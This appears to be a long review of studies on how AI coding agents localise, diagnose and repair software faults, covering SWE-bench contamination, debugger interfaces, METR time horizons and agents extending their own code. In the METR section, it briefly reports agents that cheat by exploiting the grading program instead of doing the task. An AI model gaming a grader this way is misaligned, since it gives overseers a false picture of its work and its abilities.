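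Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated how much memorisation affects success rates. They treated a repair as probably seen in training if the model could complete rare snippets from the project's code and the repair was still in the project when the model's training data ended. When they removed tasks with such repairs from Verified, GPT-4's success rate fell from 22.4% to 12.9%. The best submission in their study, whose data run to October 2025, fell only from 78.8% to 74.7%.

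These drops may be partly because the unseen tasks are harder on average, which could lower a model's score even if it had memorised nothing. A repair counts as seen only if close matches for all its parts are still in the project, or if the project's current code passes the same tests, so repairs with many parts are more likely to count as unseen. For the best submission, the unseen group contained 29% of the tasks that people had judged to take under 15 minutes, but 60% of those judged to take one to four hours.

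The benchmarks are still useful for tracking broad progress. Wu and colleagues found that when they removed the suspect tasks, scores fell less for the systems that had scored higher, and they concluded that the improvement over time is real. A difference of two or three points between top systems is much less informative, and a single score can't show how often an agent will repair faults in a company's own code.

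### Is the number of files a cause or a marker?

Wu and colleagues also compared the unseen Verified tasks that all ten top submissions solved with those that all ten failed. Their counts give this table:

| Files the repair changes | All ten solved | All ten failed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 10 |
| Several | 12 | 15 |

The submissions all solved 83% of the single-file tasks in the table and 44% of the multi-file tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with dependencies between files.

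But the two groups differ in other ways. The issue contained a hint at the solution in 21 of the 61 solved tasks and in none of the 25 failed ones. Some of the 25 may also have faulty tests, since OpenAI found many faulty tests among tasks that models often fail. The table also leaves out every task that some submissions solved and others didn't. The table shows that repairs across several files fail more often, but not that the extra files cause the failures.

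Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, tried to separate the size of a repair from the difficulty of the task. Their agent, developed at Fujitsu, ran Qwen3.5-27B eight times on each Verified task and chose a patch by running the tests from all eight runs on each candidate. It solved 374 of the 500 tasks. Its success rate was 81.7% when its patch changed one to four lines and 41.7% when it changed more than 100.

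They then adjusted for how well other systems had done on the same tasks, the agent's running time, and its number of model calls. With these adjustments, patch size was no longer a statistically significant predictor of failure. They conclude that hard tasks tend to produce both large patches and failures.

Success across the eight runs also depended heavily on the task. A single run solved 67.7% of the tasks on average. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, all eight runs would succeed on only about 4% of the tasks. Instead, all eight succeeded on 47% and all eight failed on 18%. Anything that tends to occur with hard tasks, including a large patch, will therefore look like a cause of failure.

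However, the adjustment could hide a real effect. If some tasks are hard because they need many edits, other systems will fail them too, and adjusting for those failures removes much of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The result shows that patch size adds little information once we know how other systems did, but it doesn't rule out that extra edits make tasks harder.

Measuring size by the agent's own patch can also be misleading. An agent that has misunderstood a fault may write a hundred lines where the developers needed two, and in that case the failure caused the large patch. The number of changed lines is also an imperfect substitute for the number of files, since a hundred changed lines can all be in one file.

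Tasks that are hard for agents are often hard for people too. The best submission in the BenchChecker study solved 87% of the Verified tasks judged to take a person under 15 minutes, 79% of those judged to take 15 minutes to an hour, and 45% of those judged to take one to four hours. Hariharan and colleagues solved eight of their own tasks by hand in four to 30 minutes each. They also looked at two of the hardest and thought those would take several hours.

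A better test, which none of these studies ran, would keep the fault and the edits the same and change only the number of files. Researchers could take a program whose repair needs edits to five functions, make one version with all five in a single file and another with each in its own file, and give both versions to the same agents.

On current evidence, the number of edits probably causes some failures, because each edit is another chance to miss something or contradict an earlier choice. The number of files looks more like a marker of difficulty. Repairs that span more files also tend to involve edits that differ from one another, vague issue reports and code that is hard to locate, and each of these can make a repair fail.

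Little of this requires planning far ahead. To repair the shop's code, the agent has to decide once that prices are in cents, search for every use of the price, and update each one to match. It could keep a list of the uses and work through them one at a time. If it missed the refund module, the cause would more likely be an incomplete search or a missing refund test than a failure to plan five edits ahead.

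## Testing an explanation and giving it up when it fails

An agent that has edited every file it meant to edit still doesn't know whether its explanation of the fault was right. It can run a test, but a badly made edit can cause the test to fail even when the explanation is correct, and a test that checks too little can pass when the explanation is wrong.

### Where 243 attempts went wrong

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, looked for the first serious mistake in each failed repair. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three attempts at each, all with Mini-SWE-Agent. Of the 900 attempts, 657 passed the hidden tests and 243 failed. (DISTDEBUG-BENCH, the test on distributed systems, comes from a separate paper whose first author is also named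 Jiang.)

Three of the researchers went through the failures by hand, comparing each patch with the developers' repair and tracing the trajectory back to the point where it went wrong. Each failure got one label:

| Stage | Typical mistake | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Misreads the issue or trusts a bad hint | 71 | 29.2% |
| Localisation | Misses a place that needs a change | 17 | 7.0% |
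| Strategy and logic | Repairs only part of the fault, or repairs it in a harmful way | 90 | 37.0% |
| Making the edit | The editing command fails unnoticed | 4 | 1.6% |
| Validation | Breaks something else, or doesn't match what the hidden tests demand | 61 | 25.1% |

Working out the repair failed most often, while localisation spoiled fewer than 2% of the 900 attempts. (The paper's abstract calls localisation the stage with the fewest failures, although in its own table making the edit has fewer.)

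The researchers judged that in 40 of the validation failures the patch was sound and the hidden tests were too strict. For example, Gemini passed an option to a program as two pieces of text where the test expected one, though Python accepts both forms. Without these 40, strategy and logic account for 44% of the failures.

Few of Gemini's failures were due to chance. It solved 69 tasks in all three attempts, seven in one or two, and 24 in none. Those 24 tasks account for 72 of its 82 failures.

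By the benchmark's estimates, an experienced engineer would need under an hour for 91 of the 100 tasks and one to four hours for the other nine. The study is therefore weak evidence about which stage fails most in longer tasks.

### A partial fix, a needless rewrite and a bad hint

Astropy, an astronomy library, can write a table to a text file and read it back. In one issue, someone asked for a way to add header rows to the file. Claude changed the code that writes the table but not the code that reads it, so when the program read the file back, it treated the new header rows as data and crashed.

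Jiang and colleagues count this partial fix as a failure of strategy. They count a failure as one of localisation only when the agent never inspected or changed another place that needed an edit, as in a Django task where the models updated the main database module but missed a related class in the PostgreSQL module. A different team might have counted Astropy's reading code as a missed location too, so the 7% depends partly on how localisation failures are defined.

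GPT-5 made the needless rewrite. Sphinx, a documentation generator, needed to emit an event whenever one document included another. GPT-5 copied more than 100 lines from a separate library, Docutils, into Sphinx and changed the copy, which would not have received later security fixes made in Docutils. Sphinx's developers instead intercepted the single function that inserts the included text.

The bad hint came from a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. One of its functions draws a curve by trying a series of thresholds, and the first threshold has to be higher than every score so that the curve starts at zero. The user suggested capping the thresholds at 1, and Gemini wrote a patch that did so where it could. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity.

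Gemini's code, as printed in the paper, switches to a higher threshold whenever 1 would be too low, so its curve should still start at zero. The patch may have failed only because the test expected infinity. Even so, the researchers traced nine failures in each of the three models to a user's hint or an old note in the code.

These examples don't show that the models looked too few steps ahead, although Jiang and colleagues recommend that agents plan more systematically before they edit. A single experiment, writing a table and reading it back, would have exposed the partial fix in Astropy.

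### Giving up the right explanation

In one of the four editing failures, GPT-5 rejected a correct explanation. A scikit-learn function that groups values into bins was producing bin edges in the wrong order. GPT-5 correctly determined that the program had to sort the cluster centres first, and wrote a command to add a line that did this. The command searched for text that didn't match the file, so it changed nothing, but it still reported success. When the test failed again, GPT-5 concluded that its explanation was wrong and switched to a worse repair, sorting the edges at the end.

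A failed test alone doesn't show whether the explanation or the edit was wrong. Suppose an agent's explanation is right 80% of the time, and it then makes the repair correctly 75% of the time. If a wrong explanation never passes, 60% of its patches pass. Among the 40% that fail, the chance that the explanation was right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.75} = 0.5$$

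An agent that drops its explanation after every failed test would discard a correct explanation half the time. It can avoid some of these mistakes by rereading the file to check whether the edit is there, or by changing the suspect value in the running program before writing a patch.

GPT-5 generated about 15,800 tokens on average in its failed attempts, compared with 8,200 in its successful ones, and the extra reasoning rarely produced a working repair.

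### Telling the agent where the fault is

If agents seldom fail at localisation, telling them the location shouldn't help much. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested this in *From Finding to Fixing* on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 854 Java faults from Defects4J. They ran three inexpensive models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) with and without a list of suspicious locations from a separate localisation tool. They used three such tools for each benchmark, which gave 16,248 trajectories and 18 comparisons.

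The lists changed the success rate by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and 17 of the 18 changes were negative. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the lists probably made little difference. Even without a list, the agents opened a file that the developers' repair changed in 89–99% of tasks. With a list, they opened one up to two steps sooner, but in 13 of the 18 comparisons the localisation tool used more tokens than it saved.

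Some lists of suggested files contained no correct file. Agents began with a suggested file in 35–100% of these cases, depending on the model and tool. Of the runs that started this way, GPT-5.6 Luna later reached a correct file in 67–91%, DeepSeek in 57–96% and Gemini in 35–67%. In one Mockito task, the agent followed the function calls from the suggested code to the place that set the wrong value.

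An agent can reach the right file and still fail to repair the fault. Shi and colleagues read 40 runs with wrong suggestions by hand. In 17 of them the agent made its main edit outside the suggested code, and 13 of those patches (76%) passed the official tests. In the other 23 it stayed in the suggested code, and nine (39%) passed. Giving up the suggestion was associated with more success, but a wrong suggestion may also be easier to abandon when the fault is easier to fix.

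To find the most that better localisation could achieve, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna the names of the functions or classes that the developers had changed. In other runs they gave it a description of the cause, or both:

| Tasks | No help | Location | Cause | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| The same, with location clues removed from the issues | 68.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
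| SWE-bench Multimodal (issues with images) | 33.3% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 221 bugs | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

On three of the four sets, knowing the cause helped more than knowing the location. These gains are probably upper limits, because a model wrote the descriptions after seeing the developers' patch and may have hinted at the repair despite instructions not to.

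The Pro bugs most resemble the online shop's, since 83% of their repairs span several files. On these bugs, giving the agent both the correct location and the cause raised the score by only 2.7 points, or six tasks. Some of the remaining failures may come from the defective tasks that OpenAI found in Pro. The rest suggest that an agent can know where a fault is and what causes it but still write an incomplete repair.

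### Adding a diagnosis

*SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that gives the repair agent a diagnosis along with the location. A reasoning model explores the code for up to 20 turns, using tools to read files, search, list directories and follow imports between modules. For each suspect location, it then writes down why the location matters, the root cause, an idea for the repair, what else depends on the code, and what to test.

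In one Django task, a check rejected a way of sorting records that worked. SHERLOC identified two lines of the check and attributed the error to the check recognising only some of the conditions that users may sort by. It proposed making the check look up the others as well.

The researchers gave these reports to five repair models, each in two agent frameworks, on the 500 Verified tasks. They report an average gain of 5.95 percentage points, but this figure uses the better of two versions in each of the ten settings. One version kept only the reports that GPT-5.2 had rated highly after seeing the developers' patch, which doesn't exist for an unsolved bug. The other version, which a developer could use, gained 4.39 points on average and reduced the agents' total token use by 23%, not counting SHERLOC's own search.

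The average hides large differences between models. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 44.7% to 54.0% in one framework, while the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B stayed at 63.0% there. MiniMax-M2.5 lost four to five points in both frameworks.

The small models probably improved because a stronger model had done part of the reasoning for them. SHERLOC normally runs on Qwen3-235B. When Tamoyan and colleagues ran it on a 30-billion-parameter model instead, its reports no longer improved Qwen3-Coder-30B's results. This may also explain why Shi and colleagues found so little benefit. In their study, the same model listed the locations and wrote the repair, and the list didn't suggest how to make the repair.

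Bad diagnoses lowered the agent's success rate. With the 317 reports that GPT-5.2 rated 4 or more out of 5, Qwen3-Coder-480B's success rate in the other framework rose from 74.8% to 80.4%. With the remaining reports, it fell from 38.5% to 31.3%. The low starting rate shows that these faults were already hard, so the agent got the worst reports on the faults where it most needed help.

### What a debugger adds

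An agent can also gather its own evidence from the running program. A breakpoint marks a place in the code where the debugger pauses the program. An engineer working on the shop could set a conditional breakpoint at the end of the price module that stops the program only when a price exceeds €1,000. While the program is paused, she can inspect its state, including the value of each variable and the chain of function calls that led there. She can then continue one line at a time to see which line turns 20 into 2,000.

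An agent needs a model call for every such command, and most of these commands reveal very little. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results of debug-gym, a 2025 environment that gave agents access to pdb, Python's standard debugger. On a subset of SWE-bench, pdb lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

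In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) redesigned the debugger for agents. Their interface, ADI, shows a whole function call at once, as a record with five parts:

$$(\text{call},\ \text{caller},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{result},\ \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ lists the lines that ran, in order, with every variable each line changed. For long loops, it keeps only the first and last iterations. The agent can move forwards or backwards between calls, set conditional breakpoints on functions, and display a tree of the calls below the current one.

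A function in Astropy returned a wrong matrix for nested models, with no error message. An agent using pdb issued 29 commands without clear progress. With ADI, the call tree showed correct values going into one helper function and a wrong matrix coming out. The agent paused the program there and saw that the helper filled part of the matrix with ones instead of copying the existing values.

Xiang and colleagues compared three versions of one agent on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025:

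| Version | Tasks solved | Patch covers the right files | Patch covers the right lines | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 55.0% | 77.0% | 47.0% | $1.02 |
| With pdb | 55.8% | 76.4% | 46.4% | $1.62 |
| With ADI | 63.8% | 78.8% | 51.2% | $1.28 |

The agent tried pdb in 191 tasks and abandoned it in 53% of them. With ADI, the agent solved 8.8 percentage points more tasks than the version without a debugger, but its patches covered the right files only 1.8 points more often. Seeing runtime values seems to have helped the agent mainly to understand code it had already found. Weaker models gained less (GPT-4o went from 32.6% to 36.2%) and used ADI less often.

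### Whether newer models still need one

Daxerer and colleagues ran their experiment in October 2026 with Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8. They planted 610 single-line faults in 144 short Python programs from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. In one program, which finds the best profit from buying and selling a share, they changed a minus sign to a plus. The model received the exercise description and the faulty code, and had to name the faulty line.

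Because the exercises are public, a model might remember the correct solution. The researchers therefore also made 3,022 rewritten versions that behave identically, for example by renaming variables, adding useless code or restructuring loops. They ran each program with no tools, with optional tools, and with an instruction to use the tools. The tools were an interactive debugger and a command for running test scripts. These are the results on the rewritten programs:

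| Model | No tools | Optional tools | Told to use tools | Tokens when told, relative to no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 27.0 times |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 14.7 times |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 18.4 times |

The models could find nearly all the faults just by reading. They used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs when the tools were optional. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually ran a short script instead, and Luna 6 mostly answered without any tool.

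That restraint was economical. Luna 6 used about 2,000 tokens per run without tools, 3,300 with optional tools and 55,000 when told to use them. Dividing the extra tokens by the extra accuracy gives the cost of each additional fault it found:

$$\frac{3{,}300 - 2{,}000}{0.015} \approx 87{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{55{,}000 - 2{,}000}{0.021} \approx 2{,}500{,}000$$

These programs are much simpler than the online shop. The faulty ones typically had 12 to 14 lines, the description stated exactly what the code should do, and the model was told that there was one bug. In a large program, the relevant code doesn't fit on one page, and the value that went wrong may depend on a database or a user's settings. Daxerer and colleagues tested new models on tiny programs, and Xiang and colleagues tested older models on whole projects, so neither study shows how much a debugger would help a late-2026 model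 with a fault that crosses modules.

### When a passing test confirms the wrong explanation

More evidence helps only if it can distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. In the shop example, the easy patch would pass a test that checks only the invoice. An agent that blames the invoice module would take the passing test as confirmation and stop looking.

Let $r$ be the share of patches that are right before testing, and $b$ the chance that a wrong patch passes. If every right patch passes, the share of passing patches that are right is

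$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,b}$$

With $r = 0.5$, passing a test that one in ten wrong patches would also pass raises the probability that a patch is correct to 91%. If every wrong patch would pass, the probability stays at 50%.

Passing a single test can be weak evidence that a patch is right. In the study by Böhme and colleagues, 100 of the engineers' 108 wrong patches passed the test that had originally failed, so $b$ was about 93%. Passing the test raised the chance that a patch was right from 63% to only 65%. The participants could run the test while they worked, and presumably kept going until it passed.

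A coding agent works in the same way. Suppose an agent with a wrong explanation tries eight unrelated patches, and each wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing the test. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so the test is a less reliable check when the agent can keep trying patches than when it tries only one.

After reading the issue and forming an explanation, the agent often writes its own test, a script to reproduce the failure. If it has misunderstood the issue, the script may contain the same misunderstanding. In the Astropy task, for example, Claude's partial fix would have passed a script that only wrote a table.

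Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the 243 failures exclude wrong patches that also pass the hidden tests, because the benchmark counts those patches as successes. Partial fixes may therefore be more common than they report, since a patch that repairs only the tested part of a fault would be counted as a success.

One remedy is to test a prediction about something other than the symptom, as the engineer did with the card charge. Another is to hide some tests from the agent until it has finished, so that it can't adjust its patch to them.

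### Why finding the fault is easier inside one repository

Localisation results look much better on SWE-bench Verified than on DISTDEBUG-BENCH, where even GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than those in the repair studies, missed about a quarter of the faulty blocks. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because Shi and colleagues counted whether an agent opened a correct file at any point, while DISTDEBUG-BENCH requires the agent to name the faulty lines. Localisation isn't easy in a single repository either when judged by that stricter standard. Even with ADI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches covered the right lines in only 51% of tasks.

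Repair tests also accept a fix made in an unexpected place. Shi and colleagues compared successful patches for the same Verified task and found that the patches changed different lines in 39% of cases and different files in 12%. An agent that names one of these alternative locations in a localisation test gets no credit.

Issues in a single repository also tend to contain better clues. In 40 runs where the agent wasn't told where the bug was, 30 agents began by searching for a name given in the issue or the failing test, seven opened a file that the issue or test pointed to, and three guessed the name of the code from the name of a test. Most reports in DISTDEBUG-BENCH don't name the faulty method. But missing clues can't be the whole explanation, because removing such clues from the Verified issues lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by only five percentage points.

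The other important difference is whether the agent can test its guess. In a Python project, it can usually reproduce the failure with a short script, print a value, and find out within seconds that it is looking in the wrong place. Reproducing a failure in a distributed system may take several servers, a restart at the right moment, and messages that arrive in a particular order. The DISTDEBUG-BENCH agents also had instructions to avoid long-running tests. Even ADI would be of limited use for such failures, because it reruns the program about five times per task and needs the failure to recur each time. Xiang and colleagues expect it to work less well for timing-dependent faults. An agent that settles on a plausible but wrong explanation in ZooKeeper's election code may therefore never see a result that contradicts it.

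## Work that lasts for hours or builds on earlier changes

Most of the repair studies so far gave an agent human-written code and graded a single patch. In daily use, an agent may also work on a job that would take a person a whole day, or add to code it changed last week. If a patch based on a wrong explanation of a bug passes its test, it becomes part of the program the agent has to build on.

### How METR measures a time horizon

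METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

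An agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. $H$ is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t = H$. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve is at 80%.

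In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. If 16 hours were exact, $\beta$ would be about 0.83, and the model would complete 91% of one-hour tasks. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at under four minutes, so the 16-hour figure depends heavily on accepting failure half the time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

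The result also depends on how METR scores runs in which the agent cheats, for example by exploiting the grading program instead of doing the task. METR got three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it counted these runs, and said the values weren't robust.

Other choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

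METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

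### Why a long horizon doesn't mean deep lookahead

The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

A time horizon doesn't measure lookahead depth either. The walker in the forest kept going for six hours without seeing past the next mark. A strong chess player may need only five minutes to solve a puzzle that requires looking nine plies ahead. METR's example of a typical task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, and that mostly requires an agent to remember what it has already tried.

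METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people could share the work.

Task length also leaves much of a model's success or failure unexplained. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third. If its failures were random slips that become more likely as a task goes on, most of these tasks should have shown a mixture of successes and failures. A task's particular requirements seem to matter at least as much as its length.

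### Adding features to one's own program

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it several times. The current version has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. At each checkpoint, the agent receives only the new requirements and its own code, so it doesn't know what later checkpoints will require, and it never sees the tests.

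None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% if tests from earlier checkpoints don't count. So in almost half the cases where its new features worked, it failed tests from earlier checkpoints.

The code also got messier. Orlanski and colleagues measure this partly by how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions, which they call erosion. They give each function $f$ a mass,

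$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where $CC(f)$ is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. A function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 160, and one with 4 paths and 25 lines has a mass of 20. A program with one of the first kind and eight of the second has an erosion of 0.5.

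Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 human projects. It would be natural to conclude that agents fail at later checkpoints because they can no longer work with their own tangled code. But instructions that produced tidier code didn't produce more correct code. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| Instructions | All tests passed | New tests passed | Erosion |
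|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 |
| Avoid a list of bad habits | 9.2% | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Write a plan before coding | 8.2% | 24.0% | 0.29 |

Planning first also made the code tidier, but no more successful. The drops in the first column amount to 11 and 13 checkpoints, and the first row is the best of the model's runs with the basic instructions, so the other two rows may not really be worse, but they show no benefit either.

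*SlopCodeBench* can't show how much an agent's earlier work harms its later work, because the later checkpoints may be harder. To measure that harm, researchers have to give the same agent the same task on two versions of the code.

### Untidy code or broken behaviour

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, using a method called CodeThread. They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Pro, and deleted the bodies of certain functions. A model rewrote them, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the existing tests without already solving the original issue. The model then tried to resolve that issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the developers'.

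The models usually did worse on their own code than on the developers' code. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the difference was 13.1 percentage points for GLM 4.7, 7.7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 6.9 for MiniMax M2.5, while GPT-5 did 0.8 points better on its own code. In 454 cases, a model succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those cases it was the developers' version.

When a rewrite changed how the code handled invalid input or errors, the odds in favour of the developers' version rose by a factor of 1.83. In the online shop, for example, a rewritten price module might return nothing for a book without a price, where the original reported an error. If no test covers that case, the difference stays hidden until another module relies on the error. These changes explain only part of the gap, since an AI judge traced the failing test to such a change in 20.6% of the cases it examined.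 The length and complexity of the rewritten functions didn't predict which version would succeed.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found clearer evidence that broken behaviour is the main way earlier changes make later ones harder. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. They ran five coding systems with two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each system attempted the second and third changes starting from the developers' code and again starting from its own, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

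Starting from their own code, the systems completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks. If the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14 points. Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs by whether the agent's code had passed those earlier tests before the new task began:

| State of the agent's code at the start | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code |
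|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The first row exaggerates the harm, because an agent that starts with a failing test has to fix that failure as well as do the new task. When only the new task counted, agents that started with a failing test still did 7.6 points worse. In the second row, the agents did as well on their own code as on the developers', or slightly better (a difference of 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.1).

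In one case, an agent working on a library that reads lists of code changes had to add a function that accepts them as a single string. It split the string into lines and lost the line-ending characters, so the hidden tests failed. Its next task was to make the main part of the library accept strings too. It read its earlier function, copied the method, and failed in the same way. The agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

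The two studies don't fully agree. CodeThread's rewritten functions had also passed their tests, yet the models did worse on them. One reason may be that CodeThread's second task directly involves the code the model has just rewritten, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain don't depend on the earlier changes. CodeThread also used older models.

### Twenty requests in a row

The results of a larger study from Amazon mostly match those of SWE-Maintain. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation with the code left by the previous request. When that code had passed its checks, it made little difference whether the agent or the developers had written it (one percentage point on average).

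On average, the agents left a fully working program at the end of 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 66.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 53.2%. In 39% of attempts, the agent completed all 20 requests without failing one or breaking an earlier feature. Small errors on individual requests would be enough to produce roughly this result, without any special weakness in long-term planning. An agent that completes 95% of requests would complete 20 in a row $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time.

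Once a request has failed unnoticed, however, the next one is more likely to fail. The table shows the success rate of the next request by the number of earlier requests that are still failing:

| Model | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |

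Some of this decline occurs because harder requests tend to follow failures. To check for this, Cuadron and Gupta ran the same requests starting from the developers' code, and the requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. They were also poor at reviewing finished code. The four Claude models and three others accepted 77–95% of wrong solutions, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of correct ones.

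After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, although an earlier feature broke at some point in more of the chains. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it no longer harmed later requests. Restarting on the same code without the message didn't help. For the two models in one comparison, telling the agent once which test had failed worked about as well as three rounds of telling it that something was wrong.

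Many of the projects are small, and language models wrote the requests, so the exact rates may not carry over to a company's own code.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, is the strongest counterexample to the claim that models can't sustain long work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to move Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

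The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun into Rust. He found his first arrangement too slow, so he split the work into four parts. Each part had its own copy of the code and 16 agents, 64 in total. The agents had instructions not to run slow commands, including Rust's build tool. Each batch of changes went through two reviews for faults before an agent saved it. The translation took about two days.

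At that point nothing compiled. The compiler reported about 1,600 errors, or one for every 335 lines of the original, and Claude worked through them one section of the program at a time in roughly 12 hours.

A port suits agents unusually well because the existing program defines most of what the new one should do. An agent translating a function can read the Zig version and doesn't have to decide which features users will want. The new program should behave like the old one, so Bun's existing tests could check the result. Running agents in parallel saved time and kept each agent's share of the work small, and the agents didn't have to foresee the whole port.

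Sumner did much of the planning. He chose the order of the stages, divided the work and changed the arrangement when it was too slow. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, also points to the trial runs and calls the project extremely sophisticated engineering. The project is good evidence that agents can complete a very large job under an expert's direction, but weaker evidence that they could have organised it themselves.

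Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Sumner says that Claude Code has used it since June and that almost nobody noticed. Willison found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was higher than that of the latest public release. This supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the port, though it can't show how many faults remain.

### How often people step in

OpenAI's own figures for everyday work are less impressive. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Since that figure covers only successful tasks, the agents must have finished fewer than half of all such tasks correctly on their own.

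This is consistent with METR's 16-hour figure, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR also compares agents with people new to the project, who take longer than an engineer who knows the code. A task inside OpenAI may depend on earlier conversations, other people's work, or a goal that hasn't been fully explained. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges the quality of the whole result instead of scoring it automatically.

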